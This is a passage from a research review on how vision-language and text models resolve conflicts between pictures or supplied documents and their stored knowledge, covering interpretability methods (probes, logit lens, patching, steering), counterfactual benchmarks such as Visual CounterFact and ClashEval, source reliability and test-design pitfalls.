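The *h* values are the activations at one layer, *w* and *b* are the weights and constant set by training, and σ turns the sum into a probability. If the classifier also works on new pictures, the activations contain the colour in a simple form. Researchers prefer a simple classifier because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself.

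The *logit lens* shows which answer scores highest at each layer. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. When a model is asked about a blue banana, researchers can follow the scores for "blue" and "yellow" from layer to layer.

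Both methods are correlational. They show what the activations contain or which answer they favour, but not whether the model's answer depends on them.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model's activations affect its answer by changing them. Researchers run the model on an image of a yellow banana and save the activations at one layer, then insert them at the same layer while the model processes an image of a blue banana. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the inserted activations affected it. *Ablation* instead sets some activations to zero, and *steering* adds a chosen list of numbers to them. All three methods are causal, but they show only that a change at that point can alter the answer, and the model's own errors may have another cause.

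### Blue strawberries

Much of this research uses Visual CounterFact, a dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025). It has 575 pairs of pictures in which an object's colour changes, such as a red strawberry and a blue one, and 877 in which relative sizes change, such as a fly drawn larger than a strawberry. The colour edits preserve texture and shading.

The researchers tested LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. On questions like "What color is this strawberry?", the models answered correctly for 82–84% of the recoloured objects, almost as often as for the ordinary ones. On questions like "What color are most strawberries?", they were right 84–87% of the time with ordinary pictures but only 38–47% with recoloured ones. Their main error was the reverse of the one with the five-legged dog, because they gave the colour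 in the picture when asked about strawberries in general.

When LLaVA-Next was asked about the colour of most strawberries, the logit lens showed the usual colour gaining strength in the middle and later layers before the picture's colour overtook it. The paper describes this as the general pattern, but the leading answer changed on only 25% of the colour items in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro, compared with 58% in LLaVA-Next.

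To steer the models, Golovanevsky and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the "most" question from those for the "this" question, then added the difference to the models' activations. Among items the models had first got wrong, this changed 90–94% of colour answers from the usual colour to the colour in the picture. Steering in the other direction worked on 46–57%. The average for the first direction is 92.5% in this version of the paper but 99.3% in the abstract of the conference version.

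### Is the colour missing or unused?

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked why models sometimes call a blue banana yellow. They tested ten models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 493 recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 ultimately favoured the pictured colour over the object's usual colour on 58% of the items, and other models did so on up to 96%.

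The first test measured the distance between the activations for each recoloured picture and those for the ordinary version. If the errors came from poor perception, this distance should be smaller when the model answers wrongly. Across the ten models, the average distance for right answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for wrong ones. The difference was not statistically significant in six models, and in three of the other four, the distance was larger for wrong answers.

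The researchers also trained linear probes on seven of the models, because a large distance does not show that the activations contain the colour. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random picture with the property above a random picture without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A tenth of the way through the network, every probe scored at least 0.86, and its average confidence was nearly the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or incorrectly.

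This is good evidence that the recolouring left a clear trace even when the model answered "yellow". It is less certain that the trace identifies the colour, because a probe might detect that a banana has an unusual colour without distinguishing blue from purple. The researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

They also report that the gap between the two answers' final scores predicted how often a model succeeded, with a correlation of 0.85 across seven models. This is nearly true by definition, because an item counts as a success when "blue" finishes ahead of "yellow", so a model with a larger average lead will usually have more successes. A more informative result is that the distance between activations hardly predicted success, either across models (correlation 0.20) or on individual items (AUC 0.53), though seven models are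 too few to rule out a moderate relation across models.

### What patching and steering add

In the patching experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested nine models on 100 objects each, inserting activations from the ordinary picture while the model processed the recoloured one. Replacing the activations at every token changed 60–84% of all answers from the picture's colour to the object's usual colour. Replacing them at only the last token changed at most 1% of answers, and replacing them at only the text tokens changed at most 2%, so nearly all the effect came from the image tokens.

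This shows that the models' correct answers depend on colour information in the image tokens, but it does not explain their wrong answers. After the swap, the model is in effect processing a yellow banana, so "yellow" is the correct answer. The researchers stress that no answer changed in the other direction, but the inserted activations came from ordinary pictures and carried no information about blue.

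Steering is more relevant to the errors. The researchers took the average difference between activations for recoloured and ordinary pictures and added it at every token. In a second method, they adjusted 100 features that a separate network had extracted from the activations. The table shows the better method for each of three models, on 293 test pictures:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
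|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 86.0% | 88.1% | 6 of 41 | 0 |
| InternVL2 | 83.6% | 87.4% | 14 of 48 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4% | 91.8% | 11 of 34 | 1 |

The largest gain from steering was 3.8 points, and at least two-thirds of each model's errors remained. *Pixels Versus Priors* changed a far larger share of answers, but it steered with a vector derived from two different questions about the same picture. That vector could change which question the model was in effect answering. The vector here came from two different pictures and could make the altered colour stand out more.

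Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, steering at layer 3 gained up to 3.8 points, while steering at the layer where the picture's colour normally becomes the leading answer gained at most 0.3. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that an intervention has to come before the model begins to resolve the conflict. But strengthening the visual signal early would also help if that signal had been too weak, which would be a problem of perception, so the steering results are consistent with both explanations.

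### Attention heads that favour one source

An *attention head* is a component that carries information from some tokens to others. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* looks for the heads that determine whether a model answers with the picture's colour or the usual one. It asks one question about what colour an object is "here" and another about what colour it is "usually". The researchers kept the picture the same and swapped activations between the two questions. In five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, only 2.5–4.8% of heads had a strong effect.

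*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* switched off the attention heads that helped the answer follow the question. This switched 68–96% of the answers about an object's usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture. The paper concludes that these models report the picture's colour by default and need a few heads, mostly in the second half of the network, to give the usual colour instead.

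Most of the same heads turned up again with a second collection, which includes scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand. The effects were weaker, at 38–59% and 4–14%, and each model had only 17 to 33 usable items.

Some of the heads may respond to the word "usually" rather than to the conflict. When the researchers kept the question fixed and varied the picture instead, switching off the heads they identified changed up to 41% of the answers about the picture. Answers about the picture can therefore depend on particular heads too, though less than answers about the usual colour do.

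The finding also concerns models that answer both questions correctly. A model that says a five-legged dog in a picture has four legs is giving the usual number instead of the number shown. Switching off the same heads while the model counts the legs would test whether they cause that error.

Research on text models had already found attention heads that seemed to specialise. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes *memory heads*, which bring in stored knowledge, and *context heads*, which bring in information from the prompt. Both kinds sit in later layers. Removing selected heads increased the use of memory by 44.0% or the use of the prompt by 38.5%.

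Later work found that these roles are not fixed. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the same component can contribute to both memory and context. In a summary of research on such heads, Fouilhé and colleagues add that a head can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions is not simply the sum of their separate effects. A head that favours memory on one set of questions is therefore an unreliable sign of memory use on another.

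Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to text models given false statements about capitals. The false capital and the real one separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, which matches the earlier work on where the choice becomes visible.

### Counting without a usual answer

Naming a colour takes fewer steps than counting. To count legs, a model has to pick out each leg, combine them into a total and turn the total into a number word. Two studies from 2026 examine these steps with objects that have no usual number, so stored knowledge cannot supply a competing answer.

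The model mentioned earlier from *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* could count black stones on a Go board only up to 49, the largest number in its training pictures. The researchers trained a probe to detect whether a single image token contained a black stone, then added up its detections across the board. The total was right even with 120 stones, although the probe's training boards had no more than 49.

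A causal check showed that the model used these activations when it counted correctly. Masking one to five of the tokens that the probe had identified as stones lowered the model's answer by exactly the number masked. The check covered only boards with up to 49 stones.

The probe locates the stones, but the researchers add them up, so the probe doesn't show that the model computed a total. The Go model did seem to have some information about the total, since it could judge whether the number of stones on a board, from 50 to 99, matched the number of characters in a text. It was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But in 74% of cases, the attention heads it needed for counting stones did not overlap with those it needed for counting characters. The researchers conclude that the model had not learned to connect large visual quantities with the number words it used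 for text.

They found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B, using smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. The probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, while the model's answers became unreliable above four stones and were almost always wrong once there were 15. However, the researchers had sized each stone to match exactly one image token, and details in ordinary images, such as a dog's extra leg, are rarely so easy to separate from their surroundings.

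El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on plain pictures of one to nine objects. Unlike in the Go study, they trained probes to read the total directly from the last text token. One set of probes predicted the true count and another predicted the count the model would give. Most types of probe could read the true count well, and at earlier layers than the model's own answer. The two sets relied on different directions in the activations, meaning different weighted combinations of the same activation values.

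The researchers steered InternVL2-1B along the true-count direction to test whether that direction affects the answer. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 points on two others, while random directions did not help, so the true-count direction can influence the answer. The researchers needed the correct count to choose which way to steer, so the method is not a practical fix for miscounting. For example, if the model said five and the answer was six, they pushed it from five towards six.

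A third kind of probe predicted whether the model's answer was wrong, which does not require knowing the correct count. When the probe predicted an error, the researchers told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 15.6 at most. In the case with the largest gain, asking again after every answer worked just as well (50.9% accuracy, compared with 50.2% using the probe) but took more computation. In some other cases, asking again after every answer lowered accuracy.

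### Attention to the counted parts

CounterCount tests models on counts that conflict with their stored knowledge. Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention from the last token to the counted parts, such as a rabbit's ears. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this attention was 35.2% higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, it was 19.6% higher. This is a correlation, and small or partly hidden parts could cause both lower attention and more errors.

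The researchers then added log(*α*) to the attention scores of the counted parts in selected heads, with *α* set to 2 or 3. This doubles or triples the parts' weight relative to other tokens, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. As reported earlier, accuracy on the edited images rose by only 3.3 points. This gain is an upper limit for the settings tried, because the researchers marked the parts by hand and chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

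They take the gain as evidence that the models had the necessary information and underused it. The intervention added no information, so it was already in the image tokens. But a model that attends more to the ears may also extract more detail from them, so the gain could come from better perception as well as better use.

### Why inside and outside tests disagree

Most of these studies conclude that the model had the detail but did not use it. However, the See, Think, Use protocol classified 69% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 89% of InternVL3.5-8B's answers about edited counting images as errors in seeing.

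The difference may arise partly because colour is easier than counting. The blue covers the whole banana, which spans many image tokens, while a fifth leg may span only a few. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on pictures that contradict stored knowledge. The models tended to follow the picture on colour and size, but stored knowledge on counts, weights and where or when a scene takes place. Results for blue bananas may therefore not apply to extra legs.

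But the same paper also tested pictures of animals with altered leg counts, taken from *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, on which three small models scored close to zero. The researchers trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the activations of the image tokens at each model's final layer. Its training pictures were all ordinary, so it had no examples of the altered animals to copy. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93–98% of them. A difference between colour and counting cannot explain this result.

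The choice of models may matter too. Li and colleagues redrew pictures from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, none of which appears in the See, Think, Use results. Settings also differ, and Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes more often when given more image tokens. None of these studies ran both an internal test and the box-drawing test on the same model with the same pictures, so the effect of model choice is unknown.

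The most convincing explanation is that the tests set different standards for perceiving a detail. In the redrawn pictures, people pick out the legs and count them, just as the researchers added up the stones on the Go board. When asked to draw boxes, the model has to pick out the legs itself. A fifth leg can be present in the image tokens even if the model never separates it from the other four, or if the information never reaches the last token, where the answer forms. The findings from the redrawn pictures and the seeing errors can therefore both be correct.

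A training experiment by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. They taught the six models to follow or ignore the picture as instructed, using only questions about where or when a scene takes place. The test counted an item as correct only if the model obeyed both instructions. The score on colour rose to nearly 80%, while counting rose from near zero but stayed well below that. If the models had already worked out the count and only favoured the wrong source, the training should have helped counting about as much as colour.

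This suggests that training the model to locate and count parts could help, as could sharper pictures and less reliance on stored knowledge. The training is the most promising of the three if people can find the fifth leg in a redrawn picture but the model cannot mark it.

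## When following the evidence is the right response

Document tests usually count it as a success when a model repeats a passage that contradicts what it has learned, while the tool tests by Yang and colleagues count this as overreliance. The model may be unable to tell the two cases apart, since both put a plausible false statement in its input.

### Three standards

The two kinds of test apply different standards, and a third is possible. In this example, a leaflet names Toronto as the capital of Canada:

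| Standard | Question that calls for it | Answer that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the source says | Which city does this leaflet name as Canada's capital? | Toronto |
| State what is true | What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa |
| Say that the two disagree | Is this leaflet right about Canada's capital? | No, it names Toronto, but the capital is Ottawa |

Many document tests include questions about the world but grade the answers by whether they match the document. If the document names another city as Canada's capital, a model that correctly answers "Ottawa" loses a point.

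Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models the same contradictions with different instructions. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 lost more than half its accuracy if a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge, but was still right 71.8% of the time if the passage was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. It therefore had trouble ignoring either the passage or its own knowledge. The own-knowledge task scores answers against the model's earlier belief, so it measures whether the model follows the instruction, not whether the belief is true.

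An instruction also works less well when the model knows little about the subject. When Jeripity Venkata told Llama 4 Maverick to use its own knowledge, it still gave the document's false answer for 56% of obscure subjects and 27% of well-known ones.

### How reliable the source is

If the user wants the truth, the best response depends on which source is more likely to be right. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the source 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on a question, and exactly one of them is right. There are two ways this can happen:

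model right, source wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

model wrong, source right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The model's own answer is right with probability 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%, so it should keep that answer. If the source is right 99% of the time, the two products become 0.009 and 0.099, and the probability falls to about 8%, so the model should follow the source.

The estimate of the model's accuracy also has to be specific to the question. The model might be right 99.9% of the time about how many legs a dog has. Its answer would then have a 91% chance of being right even when it disagrees with the source that is right 99% of the time.

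If a test doesn't state how reliable the source is, the model has to estimate it. Two models with the same knowledge could reason equally well and still give opposite answers if one assumes search results are right 80% of the time and the other 99%. A high adoption rate may therefore reflect a reasonable assumption about search engines. The override rate reduces this problem, but deferring to a very reliable source can be sensible even on questions the model can answer without it.

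Stating the reliability would make one answer better than the other, though some models use such information badly. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave models four-option questions with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy *r*. If the predictor's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by:

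3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

A predictor that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so the multiplier is 1 and its hint should have no effect. If a predictor is never right, the answer it suggests must be wrong. Yet two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, became substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer in both cases. In a related test that didn't state accuracies, a hint from the user's dog had nearly the same effect as one from a friend.

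*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow a source more often as its stated past accuracy rises. A model can do this and still follow the least accurate sources too often. It can also err earlier, by misjudging how reliable a source is. Learn2Discern, a benchmark described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), separates this error from failing to use a correct estimate of reliability.

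### Graded errors in ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested models on cases where the document was wrong and cases where the model's own answer was wrong. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and news, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing names slightly, significantly or comically. Bob Green, for example, might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

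The models were less likely to adopt an error from the document when the error was larger. In one example, GPT-4o gave a drug's maximum daily dose as 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. For every 10-point rise in a model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave its own answer, its preference for the document also fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject.

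The table shows how often each model followed the document when only one side was right:

| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

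A model that ignored every document would get the best score on a test with only wrong documents. The two columns together show that Claude Opus resisted errors much better than GPT-4o and accepted corrections just as readily. These models are now old, but the test design is still useful.

Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that uses token probabilities. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and the system keeps the answer with the higher average probability. A second version compares percentile ranks instead, because models tend to give very high probabilities to any answer based on a document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3% with the first version and to 75.4% with the second.

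The published accuracies give equal weight to cases where only the model was right and cases where only the document was. The ranked version cut GPT-4o's rate of following wrong documents from about 61% to 21%, but raised its rate of keeping a wrong answer when the document was right from about 4% to 17%. That is a gain of roughly 39 points in the first kind of case and a loss of 13 in the second, so the ranked version helps only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of such disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that their documents contain more errors than those in ordinary use.

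### Why no fixed rule suits every source

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this point. Let π be the share of documents that are right. If a rule for settling conflicts takes no account of π, its average score is:

score = π × (score with right documents) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong documents)

This is a straight line in π. The best achievable score is a curve that never lies below any of these lines, so a rule ideal for one collection of documents can be poor for another.

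One test used the same questions with right and wrong documents, giving 100 points for a correct answer, −100 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that mostly follow the document averaged 64 to 72 on right documents and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, averaged 40 on right documents and −8 on wrong ones. A method averaging 70 and −65 would beat Astute RAG overall only if at least about two-thirds of the documents were right.

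The AdaCAD method gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions, but a large change doesn't show whether the document or the model is wrong. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without a document, it gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

Another approach gives the model more information about the conflict. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) supply scores for the document's relevance, its factual consistency and the model's ability to answer unaided. They report that the rate at which misleading documents overrode the model was 29.3 points lower than with ordinary prompting. In Pham Van and Tran's test, however, the method scored 17.0 overall, while a plain Llama model scored 27.5. The two tests used different questions and mixtures of documents.

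Pham Van and Tran instead have the user state π. Their system runs the model six times to collect the model's own information about the question, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and raises or lowers the probability of the document's answer according to π. It answers only if one candidate's probability is above 50%. With the correct π, the system was never significantly worse than the best alternative at any mixture of right and wrong documents, and it was up to 26 points better.

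The system still needs a knowledgeable model. On housing law questions, which the model alone got wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and a plain reader scored 11.4. The user also has to know roughly how reliable the documents are, which is easier for a company's own handbook than for the open web.

### Training and testing for selective trust

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow et al., 2026) argues that resistance to misleading text is the wrong goal, because a model can achieve it by ignoring all added text. The paper's benchmark, MIST, presents each of 1,000 questions in four ways: with no added text, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% with no added text, 86.1% with misleading hints and 98.5% with correct ones. Seed 1.8 scored 93.3%, 56.7% and 98.1% in the same conditions, so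 it also benefited from correct hints but was far easier to mislead.

Their training method, SCOPE, starts from questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after a misleading hint. It trains the model to prefer the correct response over the wrong one in all four conditions. For Qwen3-4B, SCOPE reduced the share of correct answers that misleading hints turned wrong from 35.0% to 16.3%, with no loss of accuracy in the other conditions. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B only on misleading hints, its accuracy with correct hints collapsed.

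However, the same response is preferable in every condition of the training examples, so a model could satisfy them all by ignoring the added text. Accuracy with correct hints did not fall, which is better evidence that the model trusts hints selectively. A more demanding test would add questions that the model can answer only by accepting the hint.

### Saying that the two disagree

A model can report a conflict without knowing which side is right, so researchers can score whether it does so even when they don't know how reliable the source is. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 questions on health, psychology and economics. All five models answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time unaided. The researchers then gave the models documents that supported a wrong answer.

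When models answered multiple-choice questions and gave a short justification, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in the justification the user sees. Models that mentioned the conflict usually kept their own answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and followed the document anyway. Luo and colleagues call this *flagged adoption*, as opposed to *silent adoption*, in which the model gives no sign of a conflict. Flagged adoption is less harmful because the user has a reason to check.

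The models also received realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the document. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. As the false claims became more plausible, the share of responses that mentioned a conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. The models therefore gave the fewest warnings about the errors that users are least likely to notice. They mentioned conflicts about as often in high-stakes tasks as in low-stakes ones.

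A model that warned about every document would get a perfect disclosure score, so a test also needs correct documents. Luo and colleagues included such documents and found far fewer warnings about them, but still some.

Sources can contradict each other as well as the model. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading scheme that separates agents that mention such a conflict from those that blend the sources into one unqualified conclusion.

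### Strict adherence or judgement

Supporters of strict adherence want the model to work from the supplied text alone. Perez argues that what a model has learned about places is inherently out of date, so live map data is preferable. His benchmark therefore marks a claim's source separately from its truth. Strict adherence also makes answers easier to check. If a model silently corrects a report while summarising it, readers can't tell which figures came from the report.

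A model that grades answers also needs to follow the answer key strictly. In an example from Sun, Bai and Dredze, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the correct answer in the key was yes. The response agreed, but repeated advice from a doctored passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. That would be good judgement in a medical assistant, but a grader's job is to check whether the answer matches the key.

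The argument for letting the model weigh the text is that following bad text can produce bad answers. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran point out that both answers were faithful to their sources, a forum joke and a satirical article. Sun, Bai and Dredze add that following text blindly could make it easier for attackers to control a model by planting text in its input.

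Weighing the text helps only if models do it well. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's earlier preference survives when it receives a suggested answer:

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + effect of the suggestion

Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1. On arithmetic problems, it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own earlier preference too little weight. For the 90% model and 80% source in the example, a *w* of 0.4 would shrink the model's initial odds from 9 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. Even if the model correctly treated the source as 80% accurate, it would then give its own answer a 38% chance instead of 69%, and would wrongly switch to the source's answer.

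On logic problems, the models also adopted 93–100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Telling a model to use its judgement may therefore have little effect, even when it can judge the answers correctly.

Following the source strictly is the better default when the question names it, as in "What does this report say?", but weighing it against what the model already knows is better when the user wants to know the answer. In either case, the model can mention the conflict. For example, "The leaflet says Toronto, but the capital is Ottawa" is both faithful to the source and true. Graders of a multiple-choice test can credit that answer only if they mark the explanation as well as the letter.

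## What these tests can miss

### From conflict to ordinary questions

A conflict test does not directly measure how a model answers when the document and the model's memory agree, as they do on most questions people ask. If a model gives the new date after someone edits the date in a document, that does not show that it took the original date from the original document.

Suppose a model always recalls an answer first and changes it only if the document gives a different one. It would get every conflict item right but still answer ordinary questions from memory. When the document doesn't contain the answer, the model may then present a remembered answer as if it came from the document. The small model that Xu and colleagues started with has scores that fit this pattern. It found the new answer in 44.5% of the edited papers, but when the researchers deleted the decisive passage, it reported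 that the evidence was missing only 22.0% of the time.

A matched pair does rule out a model that ignores the document completely, as Xu and colleagues prove. Whatever the document, such a model gives the original answer some probability *p*₀ and the new answer some probability *p*₁. These cannot add up to more than 1, so its average loss over the pair has a lower limit:

−½ (ln *p*₀ + ln *p*₁) ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.69

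A model can bring this loss down to zero either by reading both documents or by recalling an answer first and checking it afterwards. So we can't tell, even from perfect scores on matched pairs, where the model's ordinary answers come from.

An edit can also push a model towards memory that it would not otherwise have used. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and its retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages and asked again. The table shows how often two models repeated the original value, among the answers that the researchers could classify:

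| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A date that is wrong by more than a century gives the model a reason to distrust the passage that it wouldn't have if the passage were accurate. Small edits are therefore closest to ordinary use, and varying the size of the edits can show how much of the prior-following rate depends on how implausible they are. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%, so a developer should test with the prompt that the product will use.

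### Conflicts that arise naturally

In many document tests, researchers write a false statement to contradict a model that is right. People often add a search system for the opposite reason, to correct a model that is wrong or out of date. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested that case. They asked models questions from six public collections without a document, and kept the questions that a model got wrong and whose real accompanying passage contradicted its answer. They then asked again with the passage. The averages for two of the models were:

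| Answer with the real passage | Llama2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| The model's earlier wrong answer | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| A different wrong answer | 21.3% | 20.6% |

The three models in the main analysis kept between 0.1% and 6.2% of their earlier answers, depending on the collection. Longpre and colleagues had found rates of up to 20% with search queries and up to 75% with news questions.

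The realism of the passages is only one possible reason for the difference. A wrong answer is often a weak guess, which a model gives up more easily than a fact it knows well. Kortukov and colleagues also used newer models, and Longpre and colleagues had trained theirs with passages that often lacked the answer. In addition, Kortukov and colleagues counted an earlier answer as kept only if the wording matched exactly, so they probably counted some kept answers as different wrong answers. Their result shows that models readily accept real corrections of their mistakes, but it is little evidence of how models treat a document that contradicts something they know well.

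Real passages can also lead a model to keep a wrong answer because they mention it, an error that carefully edited passages prevent. One passage reports that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that had first answered "Beyoncé" when asked for the main performer could find her name in the passage and keep that answer. Llama2-7B was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer when that answer appeared in the passage. Xu and colleagues edit the whole document so that it no longer supports the original answer, which makes their items fair but easier than many real texts. A harder item could mention the original answer in another role, for example by giving 4.2 points as the previous year's gain and 2.4 as this year's.

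Search results are often less helpful than the passages in either kind of test. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built DRUID, a collection that pairs 1,329 fact-checked claims with 5,490 pieces of evidence, mostly from web searches. They paid people to label whether each piece supported or refuted its claim. Half of the automatically retrieved evidence took no clear position or was not enough to settle the claim, and conflict tests usually leave such evidence out.

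The paper calls conflicts with memory rare in retrieved text, but its own figures do not support this. Llama-3.1-8B's unaided verdict contradicted 58% of the DRUID evidence that supported a claim, compared with 97% for CounterFact, which is built from sentence templates. In Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA, the model's verdict contradicted 71% of the evidence that refuted a claim. Conflicts were therefore less common in real evidence but still frequent. They may be less frequent in ordinary use, since fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute.

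Hagström and colleagues also measured how much the evidence changed the probabilities produced by Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B. In the constructed collections, evidence against a claim often made a model more confident in it. This rarely happened with DRUID, where evidence for a claim also had less effect. The constructed collections had therefore exaggerated both the models' resistance to evidence and their tendency to follow it.

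Researchers need both kinds of test. Editing a single detail can establish that the detail changed the answer, which comparing natural documents cannot do. Natural documents can show how often the problem arises and whether models rank in the same order. Both studies here used models that are now old, so neither gives a current estimate.

### Answers that change for shallow reasons

A model can change its answer without understanding the new evidence, as Fouilhé and colleagues found when a small model copied "London" from a prompt that denied it was Poland's capital. Several simple checks can expose such shallow rules:

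| Check | Example | Correct response | Shallow rule that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "A beat B" becomes "B lost to A" | The same winner | Choose the name that comes first |
| Reversed question | "Which is bigger?" becomes "Which is smaller?" | The other object | Choose the object that stands out |
| Negated statement | "is London" becomes "is not London" | Any answer except London | Copy the city in the prompt |
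| Irrelevant addition | Another candidate answer appears under "Unrelated text" | The same answer | Copy the candidate nearest the question |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the first two checks with images. They asked three models about 100 pictures each, with eight wordings of the question. The winning answer agreed across wordings 93.9% of the time, and it stayed the same in all eight for 81.7% of the samples. The models did much worse on questions about relative size. When the researchers replaced "bigger" with "smaller", agreement fell to 48–54%. The researchers suspect the models were matching keywords, so they treat their results on size with more caution. A model can pass on colour and fail on size, so researchers need to run these checks separately for each type of question.

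After each real passage, Kortukov and colleagues inserted the words "Unrelated text" and the model's earlier wrong answer. On one collection, SQuAD, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0% and lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 77.3%. They attribute the change to the model's memory. However, the added answer came just before the question, so a model that copies the nearest candidate would make the same mistake. Adding a wrong answer that the model had never given would help separate the two explanations. If the model repeated that answer just as often, memory would have little to do with the error.

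Conversely, a model that uses the evidence well may change its answer when an edit makes the text confusing. Researchers can detect this with control versions, such as the paraphrased and padded documents that Xu and colleagues prepared.

### Learning the format of the test

Faithfulness-QA, the collection of name-swapped items by Ju and colleagues, has 79,275 items for training models and 9,910 for testing them. The same program produced all of the items, so a model trained on them could learn how the program works instead of learning to use documents.

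The program chooses each new name at random from others of the same type, and the result often looks out of place. In one passage, the Virgin Mary appears to "Kiyomori" at Lourdes in 1858. A model trained on thousands of such passages could learn to answer with whichever name looks out of place. It might score well on the test items this way, but the rule would fail on an accurate document, where no name does.

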